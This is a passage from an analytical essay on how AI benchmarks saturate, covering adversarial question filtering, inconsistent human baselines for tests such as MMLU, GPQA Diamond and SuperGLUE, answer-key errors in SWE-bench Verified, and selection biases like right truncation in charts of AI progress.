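Phang and his co-authors also found that filtering lowers the filtering model's score more than the scores of other models. This could create false progress, since a new model from a different family may beat the filtering model only because nobody picked the questions to defeat it. The effect doesn't always determine which model scores best. BERT was still the best model on HellaSwag, even though it had served as the filter. Wei and colleagues wrote SimpleQA's questions to be hard for OpenAI's models. As a check, they also tested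 Anthropic's Claude models, which did not score especially well either.

Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed about the answer. This is to be expected, because if the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the filter keeps the question.

### BIG-Bench Hard and its successor

BIG-Bench Hard is a selection of whole tasks, rather than single questions, from BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks by 450 authors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that BIG-Bench came with scores from human experts. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), the selection first excluded tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human score, or any scoring method other than multiple choice or exact match. It then excluded every task on which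 the best reported model beat the average human rater, which left 23 tasks.

This last rule ensures that AI starts below people on every task, however capable AI is in general. It probably also exaggerates the gap a little, because both scores depend partly on luck and the rule favours tasks on which the model was unlucky or the raters were lucky. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* adds that the models fell short of the average rater when asked for the answer directly. Letting the same models write out their reasoning first could therefore close some of the gap.

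By early 2025 the best models scored above 90%. Kazemi and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, found several weaknesses in the old test. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers, so guessing earned a good score. Some questions had shortcuts. In a task about recognising shapes from drawing instructions, for example, three line commands always meant a triangle.

They replaced each task with a harder one that tests a similar skill and kept revising until two of Google's own models both scored below 70%. In one task, models had to work out whether a logical expression was true or false. Making the expressions longer didn't make the task harder, because the model treated them as a line of code and ran it. The makers added statements in words and mathematics to the expressions, which could then no longer be run as code.

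At release, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% on the new benchmark and the best model specialised in reasoning scored 44.8%. These are harmonic means, which give great weight to a model's worst tasks. A model that scores 80% on one task and 5% on another has an ordinary average of 42.5% but a harmonic mean of 9.4%. Elsewhere in the paper, Kazemi and his co-authors give the best scores as 23.9% and 54.2% respectively, probably because they used a different average. Benchmark makers can therefore change the starting score by about ten points through their choice of average, without changing any questions.

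### Rejecting the questions that models answer

SimpleQA's filter for difficulty was weak. A trainer wrote a question, looked at four models' answers, and could keep the question if at least one was wrong. If each model independently had a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of the four would get it wrong about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), so many questions that models usually get right could pass. When SimpleQA came out in late 2024, GPT-4o scored 38.2% and OpenAI's newer o1-preview scored 42.7%. A trainer who answered 1,000 of the questions as a check scored 94.4%.

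Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in early 2025, had a much stricter filter. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, attracted by $500,000 in prizes and the offer of co-authorship (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Each question was first tested on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and questions without pictures were also tested on two more OpenAI models. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, one model could get it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and after expert review the public exam contains 2,500.

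The reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. In a later audit, experts disagreed with about 15.4% of the public answers. Filtering may well have raised that figure. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key and that the models failed all of these. Those 2,100 questions would have made up 16% of the 13,000 that reached reviewers. Phan and his co-authors give other reasons for the disagreement, mainly that a single reviewer may not know a decades-old paper that the answer depends on. On questions about biology, chemistry and health, the disagreement rate was about 18% with several reviewers and would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question.

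### Running the same model twice

Filtering out the questions that a model answers correctly can make scores rise later even when no model has improved, because models don't give the same answer every time. Suppose a model can never solve half of a pool of 10,000 questions but solves each of the others with a probability of 0.5. On its first run, it answers about 2,500 correctly. The makers discard these and publish the 7,500 that it failed, so its score on that run is zero. If the same model is run again on the published questions, it will get about 1,250 right, or 17%.

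Of the 7,500 questions left, the model can solve 2,500 but happened to miss them on the first run. On a second run it answers about half of those 2,500 correctly, which gives it a score of about 17% (1,250 out of 7,500). A chart that started from the first run would show a rise from 0% to 17%, even though the model had not changed.

Filtering with several models weakens the effect. The table shows by how much if every model can solve the same 5,000 questions, again with a probability of 0.5 per question.

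| Models in the filter | Questions left | Score of one of them when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 | 17% |
| 2 | 6,250 | 10% |
| 4 | about 5,300 | 3% |
| 6 | about 5,100 | 1% |

How much a second model helps depends on whether its strengths are similar to the first's. If they are unrelated, the second model removes equal shares of the questions that the first can and cannot solve, so the first still scores 17% on a rerun.

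Humanity's Last Exam shows a mild form of this. Phan and colleagues write that the low scores are "partially by design", and they attribute the nonzero scores to noise in the models' answers. The models that had served as filters later scored 2.7% (GPT-4o), 4.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 4.6% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 8.0% (o1). Guessing could account for much of these scores. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam and have at least five options each, so a model that guessed on all of them could score nearly 5% overall. The paper warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

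The exam was also hard for Grok 2, which scored 3.0% even though it was not one of the models in the filter. The rerun effect is limited in size and happens only once, so it could explain a rise of a few points soon after release, but not a rise of thirty points.

### How far the hardest tests have moved

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen by about that much. The best result in the paper was 13.4%, by OpenAI's o3-mini, which took only the text questions because it cannot process images. Stanford HAI gives 38.3% as the best score for 2025. By April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7%, according to Lee. This is fast, but the benchmark's makers, Phan and colleagues, had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

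Models improved on FrontierMath faster than people expected. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who later wrote problems for the benchmark, reports that models solved about 2% of the problems when it launched in late 2024 and that people expected them to stay below 5% for years. Guessing doesn't help, because each answer is a long exact number. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a best score of 24.83%, by GPT-5, as of September 2025.

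Epoch AI had by then added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. Epoch AI said some might remain "unsolved by AI for decades". The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that the system of that name had solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them. But the system could make unlimited calls to its underlying model, which most earlier tests did not allow.

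Progress on SimpleQA is harder to follow because other researchers have since corrected its questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found wrong labels and near-duplicates and reduced the benchmark to 1,000 questions. The best F-score on the original at release was 44.8. This measure combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with its share of correct answers among those it attempts. In September 2025, the best model on the new version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6. The real gain over those ten months was probably larger than this 10.8-point difference, because the new version was meant to be more challenging.

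### Have starting gaps shrunk?

If newer benchmarks start with a smaller gap between the best model's score and human level, models will reach human level sooner even if progress hasn't sped up. This is the sceptical reading of the charts. If the gap at release has stayed the same or grown, shorter times are evidence that progress has sped up.

The scores at release help to show which of these has happened.

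| Benchmark | Release | Best score at release | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 2018 | 59% | over 86% (2018) |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | 47.3% | "basically solved" (2023) |
| SimpleQA | 2024 | 42.7% | none on the same questions |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 2024 | about 2% | 24.83% (September 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 13.4% (text only) | 44.7% (April 2026) |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 2025 | 44.8% (harmonic mean) | none |
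| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 2025 | about 5% | 48% (May 2026) |

Nothing in these scores suggests that models start closer to the top on newer tests. They began at around 50% on the tests from 2018 and 2019, and at 43.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test from 2020. On those from 2024 and 2025 they began at 45% or less, and on three of them below 15%. Where human scores were measured in a similar way, they exceeded model scores by 29 points on SWAG, 48 on HellaSwag and 52 on SimpleQA. Seven benchmarks are a small sample, and all were meant to be hard, so tests with other aims may have followed a different pattern. For these seven, though, a smaller gap at release, in percentage points, is not a good explanation for fast gains.

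In this small group of benchmarks, the speed in points varies at least as much between tests of the same period as between periods. SWAG and HellaSwag came out less than a year apart, but models solved SWAG within months in 2018, gaining 27 points, and took about four years to close a gap of 48 points on HellaSwag. Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam came out within about six months of each other with low starting scores, and up to spring 2026 models gained points about twice as fast on Tier 4, where the best score rose by about 43 points in ten months. Comparing only HellaSwag with Tier 4 would suggest that progress has sped up, but models gained nearly as many points on SWAG within months as they did on Humanity's Last Exam in more than a year from early 2025.

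Some of that difference may come from how widely the questions vary in difficulty, which determines how much improvement a point represents. Errors in the exam's answer key may also hold its scores down. Makers have other ways to try to delay saturation, such as keeping the questions private, but *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* finds no reliable link between private questions and saturation. A benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation more consistently.

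Percentages alone can't show how the gaps compare in ability. The best evidence comes from models tested on both an old benchmark and its replacement. The model that scored 59% on SWAG scored 33.3% on HellaSwag. Models that scored over 90% on BIG-Bench Hard did far worse on its successor, and models that scored over 90% on MMLU answered few questions correctly on Humanity's Last Exam. In all three cases, the makers reopened a gap that AI had nearly closed, which counts against the sceptical reading.

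These comparisons rank the tests by difficulty but don't measure the size of the differences. Lee says that Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than MMLU, but that it is difficult to say by how much. Comparing difficulty is even harder when tests measure different abilities, so nobody can say whether FrontierMath's starting gap was larger than HellaSwag's.

Benchmark makers can reopen the gap only while they can find tasks that people still do better than models. In 2019 HellaSwag could use questions that ordinary crowd workers found almost trivial, but six years later Humanity's Last Exam needed questions that typically call for graduate-level expertise or very specialised knowledge. Most adults would probably score lower on it than o3-mini did at the start, so the exam would have had no starting gap if they had been the human baseline.

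## How "human level" is set

A human baseline depends on who takes the test. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people with language models at working out whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, got 68.5% right if they claimed expertise in English and 69.0% if they did not. The claim made almost no difference, probably because the recruiting site's description of the expertise did not make clear that the researchers meant linguistics. Local students who knew the subject got 80.8%, although English was not their first language. A model that scored 75% would be above human level compared with the crowdworkers and below it compared with the students.

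Researchers also have to combine many people's answers into one number. Suppose five people each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their average score is 80%, but the majority answer is right 94% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least three of the five miss the same question. Real people tend to miss the same questions, so the gain is usually smaller, but using the majority answer still produces a higher baseline than averaging the scores.

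The bar is higher still when a system is compared with the best person available. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that IBM's Deep Blue had to beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and IBM's Watson faced two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They write that researchers often estimate the human baseline on language tests "naively or vaguely".

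Time, tools, training and pay can also affect the human score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took a test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks for a reason if the human score is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's score. Declerck and colleagues found that papers introducing language benchmarks often omit the number and background of the people tested.

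### MMLU's two human scores

Two human baselines for MMLU are 55 points apart. The test consists of four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the test, reports scores of 34.5% for crowdworkers and 89.8% for experts. Guessing earns 25%, so the crowdworkers' score is about what people would get if they knew one answer in eight and guessed the rest.

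The second figure, 89.8%, is an estimate, not the result of people taking the test. Many of MMLU's questions come from practice material for real exams, so Hendrycks and his co-authors used the results of candidates at the 95th percentile, who do better than 95% of the others. On the US Medical Licensing Examinations, such a candidate gets about 87%. Where they had no exam results, they made what they call an educated guess. The estimate therefore describes a panel of strong specialists, one for each subject, and any single person would be unlikely to score 89.8% on the whole test.

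If the crowdworkers' score is taken as human level, the time to reach it on MMLU is zero, because models had already passed it in the paper that introduced the benchmark. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%.

Models took just over three years from MMLU's release to pass the expert estimate. The language model Chinchilla scored 67.6% in 2022. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) notes that this beat an expert forecast of 63.4% for June 2023. The result was still only about 60% of the way from the crowdworkers' score to the experts'. Among OpenAI's models, Lee gives 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Google passed the expert estimate before OpenAI, reporting 90.0% for its own model Gemini Ultra in December 2023.

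A small error in the estimate of expert performance would greatly change the date when models reached it. If the true expert level is 86%, GPT-4 reached it two and a half years after the test came out. If it is 94%, no model is likely to reach it without cheating, because Lee explains that around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which makes it impossible to score much above 93% honestly.

Those errors also cast doubt on the estimate, because the exam results behind it came from the real exams, whose answer keys are presumably better. Experts who know 89.8% of the answers but are marked wrong on every faulty question would score about 84% on MMLU as it stands, or a little more if their answers sometimes happened to match the faulty key. GPT-4 scored above 84% in 2023.

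### Two expert scores for GPQA Diamond

Sources disagree about how well experts score on GPQA Diamond. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1, its new model, was the first to beat the people with PhDs the company had recruited to answer the questions. The experts scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, according to a news story excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Stanford HAI puts the human baseline at 81.2%, which o1 did not reach.

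Sources disagree about the origin of the lower figure. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, the documentation for a version of the test that others can run, gives 69.7% and credits it to the paper that introduced GPQA. *FrontierScience*, a later OpenAI paper, credits its figure of 70% to the same paper. But OpenAI said in 2024 that it had recruited the experts itself, so the number most likely comes from those experts.

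How GPQA's Diamond questions were chosen helps explain why one expert score might be higher than another. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, describes the subset as the 198 questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts did. Choosing questions this way raises any expert's score, and it raises the validators' own scores most.

Suppose experts have an 80% chance of getting each question right in one half of a pool of test questions and a 40% chance in the other half, for an average of 60%. Two validators try every question, and the benchmark's makers keep only those that both get right, which leaves 64% of the easier half and 16% of the harder half. New experts would average 72% on the remaining questions, because most of the hard ones are gone. The two validators would score 100%, because the makers discarded every question that either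 of them missed.

OpenAI's recruits were new to the questions, so based on this example we would expect them to score lower than the validators. If Stanford's 81.2% comes from the validators, it overstates how well other experts would do. In that case, the rule also seems to have been looser in practice than Vals AI describes, since the validators would have scored 100% under a strict one.

The rule has the opposite effect on non-experts. If at most one in three of them can answer each question correctly, their average cannot exceed 33%. *FrontierScience* reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, so AI was again ahead of non-experts from the start.

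The date a model passed 81.2% is less clear than the date for o1. Stanford's 2025 edition reported a one-year gain of 48.9 points on GPQA, which, added to GPT-4's 39%, gives about 88% by the end of 2024. But the 2026 edition lists GPQA Diamond among the tests on which models had reached or approached human level since the previous report, which suggests 2025.

| Benchmark | Human baseline | Score | First known score above it | Time from release |
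|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (2020) | Crowdworkers | 34.5% | 48.9%, at release | None |
| MMLU (2020) | Experts, estimated | 89.8% | 90.0%, in December 2023 | Just over three years |
| GPQA Diamond (2023) | Non-experts | At most 33% | 39%, at release | None |
| GPQA Diamond (2023) | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Just under 70% | 78%, in September 2024 | Ten months |
| GPQA Diamond (2023) | Experts, as given by Stanford HAI | 81.2% | About 88%, in late 2024 or 2025 | One to two years |

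A chart that used crowdworkers as the human baseline for MMLU and experts for GPQA Diamond would show AI taking longer to reach human level on the newer test. Experts are the fairer baseline for both, and AI reached their level faster on GPQA Diamond. The starting gaps were also similar, at about 41 points for MMLU and 42 for GPQA Diamond, if Stanford's figure is right. This is better evidence of a speed-up than most pairs of lines in the charts, but it covers only two tests, and a point may represent more progress on one than on the other.

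Stanford's chart divides each score by the human one, so the baseline also determines how high a line can go. The height of a line above 100% is therefore a poor measure of how far AI is ahead of people. GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA about two years after the benchmark's release, which is 113% of human level with a baseline of 81.2% and 131% with a baseline of 70%. A perfect score would be plotted at 138% or more on OSWorld, where people complete at most about 72% of the tasks, but at only 105% on a test where people score 95%.

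### The people behind "superhuman" language scores

SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE were early examples of language tests that AI solved in about a year. When Declerck and colleagues checked the public rankings for their 2023 paper, the human baseline ranked 8th on SuperGLUE, 23rd on GLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0. They then examined how researchers had set those baselines.

For SQuAD 1.1, crowdworkers marked the shortest stretch of a passage that answered a question. They earned $9 an hour and were advised to answer five questions in two minutes. The dataset's makers collected at least three answers to each question, treated one as the human attempt, and used the others as the correct answers. A worker who marked a slightly longer phrase than the others did could lose the point. Declerck and colleagues think this method probably underestimates people.

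People worked under better conditions on SQuAD 2.0 than on the first version. Workers earned $10.50 an hour and had about a minute for each question, and the human score came from a majority vote. On exact matches, the best systems beat people by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second. The stronger human baseline may account for some of that difference, but the second version also added unanswerable questions, so the two margins are not directly comparable.

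The methods vary even within SuperGLUE, which has ten tasks and a human score for each. The table shows four of the tasks, with the best score among the five top-ranked systems.

| Task | Who answered | Questions answered by people | Human score | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | Four annotators, scores averaged | 300 of 1,400 | 80.0 | 77.7 |
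| MultiRC: questions about several sentences | Four native speakers, majority vote | All 166 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| RTE: does one text follow from another? | Five screened workers per question, majority vote | 500 of 3,000 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | Five screened workers per question, majority vote | 100 of 3,245 | 89.0 | 92.4 |

The systems answered every question in each test, but on seven of the ten tasks people answered only a sample. On BoolQ, people scored 89% on 100 questions, which has a margin of error of about six points either way. The top five systems scored between 90.5% and 92.4%, well within that margin, so the data don't show that any of them did better than people would have on the full test.

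Crowdworkers earned from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, another reading task, to $23.75 on six of the other tasks. The best system beat people by almost five points on ReCoRD. Low pay may have been one reason, but nobody repeated the task at a higher wage to check. Workers on the better-paid tasks first did a training round, and only those who scored at or above the median could continue. The human baseline on those tasks is therefore a vote among above-average crowdworkers rather than the score of an ordinary person.

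Wrong answer keys also lower human scores more than system scores. In one MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as wrong. A careful reader can't predict this, but a system trained on thousands of questions from the same source may pick up the benchmark makers' habits and sometimes match such a key.

At a conference in Copenhagen in 2022, 25 participants judged six items from WiC. The majority agreed with the official answer on only three. Of 149 answers, 78 (52%) matched the official ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The three items on which the majority disagreed with the official answer also appear in the paper's list of ambiguous or mislabelled cases. Six items are too few to show how common such cases are, but a low human score on items like these reflects flaws in the questions as much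 as mistakes by the participants.

Declerck and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Nangia and Bowman, who kept only the GLUE questions on which five annotators all agreed. This shifted the comparison in people's favour by more than three points on average. Some shift was inevitable, because choosing questions on which people agree helps people, much as the Diamond rule helps experts. More tellingly, on some tasks the systems did worse on these clear questions than on the full test. Systems that understood the tasks should have done better on the clear questions, so these had probably learned regularities in the unclear ones instead.

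Researchers had trained the systems at the top of these rankings on the tasks themselves. The charts show AI passing people on SuperGLUE years before 2023. But ChatGPT, the best-known AI system of early 2023, scored below the human baseline on all five SuperGLUE tasks for which the paper has results, when given no examples. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects, it scored 58% and people scored 100%.

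Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence that language models were superhuman. They add that the same faults make it impossible to claim that people were still better.

### Can an imperfect baseline still show a trend?

A defender of the charts could accept all of these faults and reply that measuring a trend requires only a consistent baseline. If every human score is a few points too low, models appear to reach human level too early on every test, but the time they take can still be shorter on newer tests than on older ones.

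Raising a test's human baseline by five points delays the date when models reach it by three months if the best score rises by 20 points a year, and by two and a half years if it rises by two. Setting every baseline too low by the same amount therefore shortens the measured time to human level more on tests where scores rise slowly. If scores rose more slowly on older tests and human baselines have always been too low, correcting them all would make the speed-up look larger.

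Human baselines vary between benchmarks. SQuAD 1.1 compares systems with one hurried crowdworker, SuperGLUE mostly with a vote among screened crowdworkers, and BIG-Bench Hard with the average rater. SimpleQA's human score comes from a single trainer. For Switchboard, researchers have published different estimates of how accurately people transcribe speech, and a system reaches human level sooner when it is compared with a lower estimate. Researchers set GLUE's human baseline only after the test's release, when models' scores were already rising.

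MMLU's line in the charts must use the expert estimate, because every line starts below human level and models outscored the crowdworkers from the start. The standard therefore rose from hurried crowdworkers for SQuAD in 2016 to the top 5% of candidates in professional exams for MMLU in 2020. GPQA Diamond continued the rise by using PhDs. Models take longer to reach the higher standard on newer tests, so the charts probably understate any speed-up over this period. The rising standard may also explain part of the slight flattening that Contextual AI saw in the curves after SuperGLUE.

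For older benchmarks, the error could be in the opposite direction. Weak crowdworker baselines shorten the times to human level on the language tests of 2016 to 2019, which would exaggerate the contrast with ImageNet if ImageNet's baseline was stricter. This probably doesn't explain the whole contrast. If a better human score had doubled GLUE's time from about one year to two, it would still be only a third of ImageNet's six. Baseline errors make differences of a few months unreliable, but a difference as large as this one can remain even when the errors are substantial.

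Inconsistent human scores are one reason why *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* measures saturation without them.

### Ceilings below 100%

Errors in a test's answer key limit how well any person or model can score. If the human baseline comes from people who took the same test, the errors lower their scores too, so the baseline stays within reach. A baseline estimated from other exams, like MMLU's, doesn't account for these errors and can be higher than any honest test-taker could score.

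It is unclear how common such faults are. Stanford HAI reports a review of nine benchmarks in which the rate of invalid questions ranged from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, the school maths test. The 42% is probably not the rate for all of GSM8K. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that were faulty. If 42% of all the answers in the key were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would score only 58%.

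SWE-bench Verified, which has been audited in detail, has 500 problems taken from bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the description and the code, writes a change, and succeeds only if the change passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after three software developers reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the models or the tests were responsible. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct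 solution didn't need, such as a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, whose *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. Programmers who met every requirement in the descriptions but failed all 82 flawed problems would score 83.6%. The best model was within three points of that, so flaws in the tests may have caused much of the apparent slowdown.

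Models can exceed 83.6% if they remember things they should not know. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not specified in the description, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. If all 31 are among the 82 flawed problems, a model that solved those 31 and every sound problem would score 89.8%. The roughly six points above 83.6% would be evidence of memory more than of programming skill. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. It has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends that other developers do the same.

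Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% of human level in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025, but it is hard to find a human baseline that fits those figures. One candidate is the programmers who made the original changes. They score 100% by design, because the tests come from the same changes. But against that baseline, the best model, at 80.9%, would be at 81% of human level.

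For 80.9% to be close to 100% of the baseline, the baseline would have to be about 81%. The 2024 figure would then correspond to a raw score of about 49%. The 71.7% in Stanford's previous edition would be 89% of that baseline, though it may come from a different version of the test.

The 93 developers who helped build the benchmark checked that the descriptions and tests were fair. They did not provide a human baseline in the usual sense, which would come from programmers who attempted the problems with the same information as the models and without seeing the tests. Even flawless programmers would probably score not much more than 83.6%, and the best model's score is 97% of that figure. "Close to 100%" is a reasonable description if it means close to the highest score the tests allow.

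Whether SWE-bench Verified counts as evidence of rapid saturation depends on which of these baselines is used. If the baseline is 81%, AI essentially reached human level within eighteen months of the benchmark's release, but if it is 100%, AI may never get there without having seen the answers.

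## Which benchmarks are plotted

Researchers have published thousands of AI benchmarks, and the best-known charts show between six and twelve of them. Those few can misrepresent the rest even if every score and human baseline is correct, because chart makers don't pick benchmarks at random. They usually choose a benchmark because it is popular, someone has measured or estimated how well people do on it, and AI has already matched people or come close. Each of these conditions may favour benchmarks that AI solves quickly.

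### How a benchmark gets onto a chart

A trend line requires several results, so a benchmark must have enough users to produce them. Only 51% of the 3,765 benchmarks in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* had results from three or more dates. Among benchmarks with enough results, chart makers tend to choose famous ones. For example, Contextual AI built its 2023 plots from language benchmarks it called "well-known."

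Larger collections also favour popular tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by major AI developers and dropped those that fewer than five reports had used. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) took 52 benchmarks from the published results of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It found that the three companies had adopted no new tests of reading comprehension or common sense after 2023, although researchers had published new ones. The companies' results therefore can't show how fast AI solves new tests of those kinds.

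Requiring a human baseline excludes more benchmarks. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tries to place people on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, but the human scores it relies on are sparse and inconsistent across levels of difficulty. Human scores are easy to collect when crowdworkers can answer each question in a minute, and hard to collect when a problem would take a professor weeks. Charts therefore tend to feature tests made of short questions. Everyday physical tasks can also lack a human score, because few people would think to measure how often an adult succeeds at loading a dishwasher. According to Stanford HAI, robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, but without a human score that result can't go on a chart comparing AI with people.

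Stanford HAI's chart of eleven benchmarks omits some tests that have a human baseline. One is ClockBench, which tests how well models read analogue clocks. The best model got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people. Stanford HAI reports these results in the same chapter as the chart.

Unsolved tests also drop out when someone turns a chart into a list of dates. Visual Capitalist (2023), a publisher of infographics, used the data behind the Contextual AI chart to list the year in which AI matched people at each of eight skills. Six skills have a year, but school maths and code generation are marked "N/A", so anyone who averages how long AI took to match people has to leave them out.

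Epoch AI has used nearly the opposite rule. It began its testing with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, because they were convenient to run, frequently used and not yet saturated. This rule excludes benchmarks that models had already saturated when Epoch AI started, so a collection chosen this way could make AI progress look slower than it is.

### Does popularity speed up the solving?

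A popular benchmark attracts people who want to beat it. Copies of its questions also spread across the web, where AI companies collect training data. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, writes that companies optimise their models for known benchmarks, which creates a feedback loop that tests of human intelligence don't have. If he is right, AI solves popular tests sooner than obscure ones of equal difficulty, and charts of popular tests overstate how quickly AI solves tests in general. He describes the feedback loop but doesn't measure its effect.

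OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is direct evidence that models have seen answers to at least one popular test. For MATH Level 5, Epoch AI worries only that developers have trained many models on mathematical material that may overlap with the questions. Neither finding shows how many months sooner a leak lets models reach human-level scores.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* provides the best statistical test of the idea. Among its 60 benchmarks, the more cited ones tend to be more saturated. But older benchmarks have had longer to collect citations, and once the researchers controlled for age, the correlation was 0.22, with a p-value of 0.12. If there were no link, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in eight. Saturation had a correlation of 0.13 with how fast citations were growing and 0.05 with how often developers used the benchmark in their reports.

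This is weak evidence against the idea, because nearly all of the 60 benchmarks were already popular, leaving few unpopular ones for comparison. The researchers also measured how closely the top models bunch together, rather than how long AI took to match people.

Popularity could also affect the measurement without affecting the models. If nobody runs the newest models on an obscure test, they may be able to beat the human baseline for years before anyone finds out. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and could fill only 42% of the table. MMLU had scores for 77% of the models, while SWE-bench Verified had scores for 21%, partly because it is newer.

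Even a large effect of popularity could produce the trend toward shorter saturation times only if it were stronger for recent tests than for old ones. That is plausible, because far more companies now compete on benchmark scores, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### Right truncation

Counting only solved benchmarks produces a downward trend by itself. Suppose that AI has always taken between one and nine years to reach human level on a new benchmark, with every time in that range equally likely. The true average is five years for every release year. Someone then lists the solved benchmarks and averages their times by release year.

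| Released | Share solved so far | Average time among the solved | Share solved within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years ago | 100% | 5 years | 12.5% |
| Four years ago | 37.5% | 2.5 years | 12.5% |
| Two years ago | 12.5% | 1.5 years | 12.5% |

AI has had time to solve every benchmark from ten years ago, so the average solving time for those is correct. A benchmark from four years ago can be on the list only if AI solved it within four years, and times between one and four years average 2.5. For benchmarks from two years ago, the average is 1.5 years. AI therefore seems to be solving benchmarks more than three times as fast, though the actual solving times haven't changed. Statisticians call this distortion right truncation because the long times, at the right-hand end of the range, are missing.

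The distortion can even hide a slowdown. Suppose that benchmarks released four years ago take between two and eighteen years to solve, averaging ten, which is twice the average for the older ones. Those already solved took between two and four years, so their average is three. The list would show the average falling from five years to three when it had really risen from five to ten.

The early claims about speed were vulnerable to this problem. When Meta AI wrote in September 2020 that benchmarks were saturating faster and faster, GLUE was about two years old, so AI could not have taken much more than two years to reach human level on it. HellaSwag and MMLU already existed, but AI hadn't solved them, so their times were not yet known.

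The same pattern appears on a larger scale in Deveci and Ataman's 52 benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as solved once a model scored at least 80%, a fixed threshold rather than a human baseline. By August 2025, models had solved 27 of the benchmarks. Of the 25 still unsolved, 15 were released in 2025, eight in 2024 and two earlier. Deveci and Ataman interpret this as a sign of rapid saturation, and they write that models had already reached the threshold on nearly all benchmarks released before 2025.

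Their counts don't quite support that. Fifteen of the unsolved benchmarks date from 2025, and ten are older. At most 37 of the 52 benchmarks predate 2025, so at least 27% of those were still unsolved. And if benchmarks were being solved at any constant speed, we would still expect most of the old ones to be solved and most of the new ones not to be.

### Counting the unsolved benchmarks too

The simplest remedy is to measure the share of all benchmarks that AI solved within a fixed period after release, such as two years. In the example above, that share is 12.5% for every group, which correctly shows no change. The method needs a full list of benchmarks, including those AI hasn't solved, and with a two-year period it can use only benchmarks that are at least two years old.

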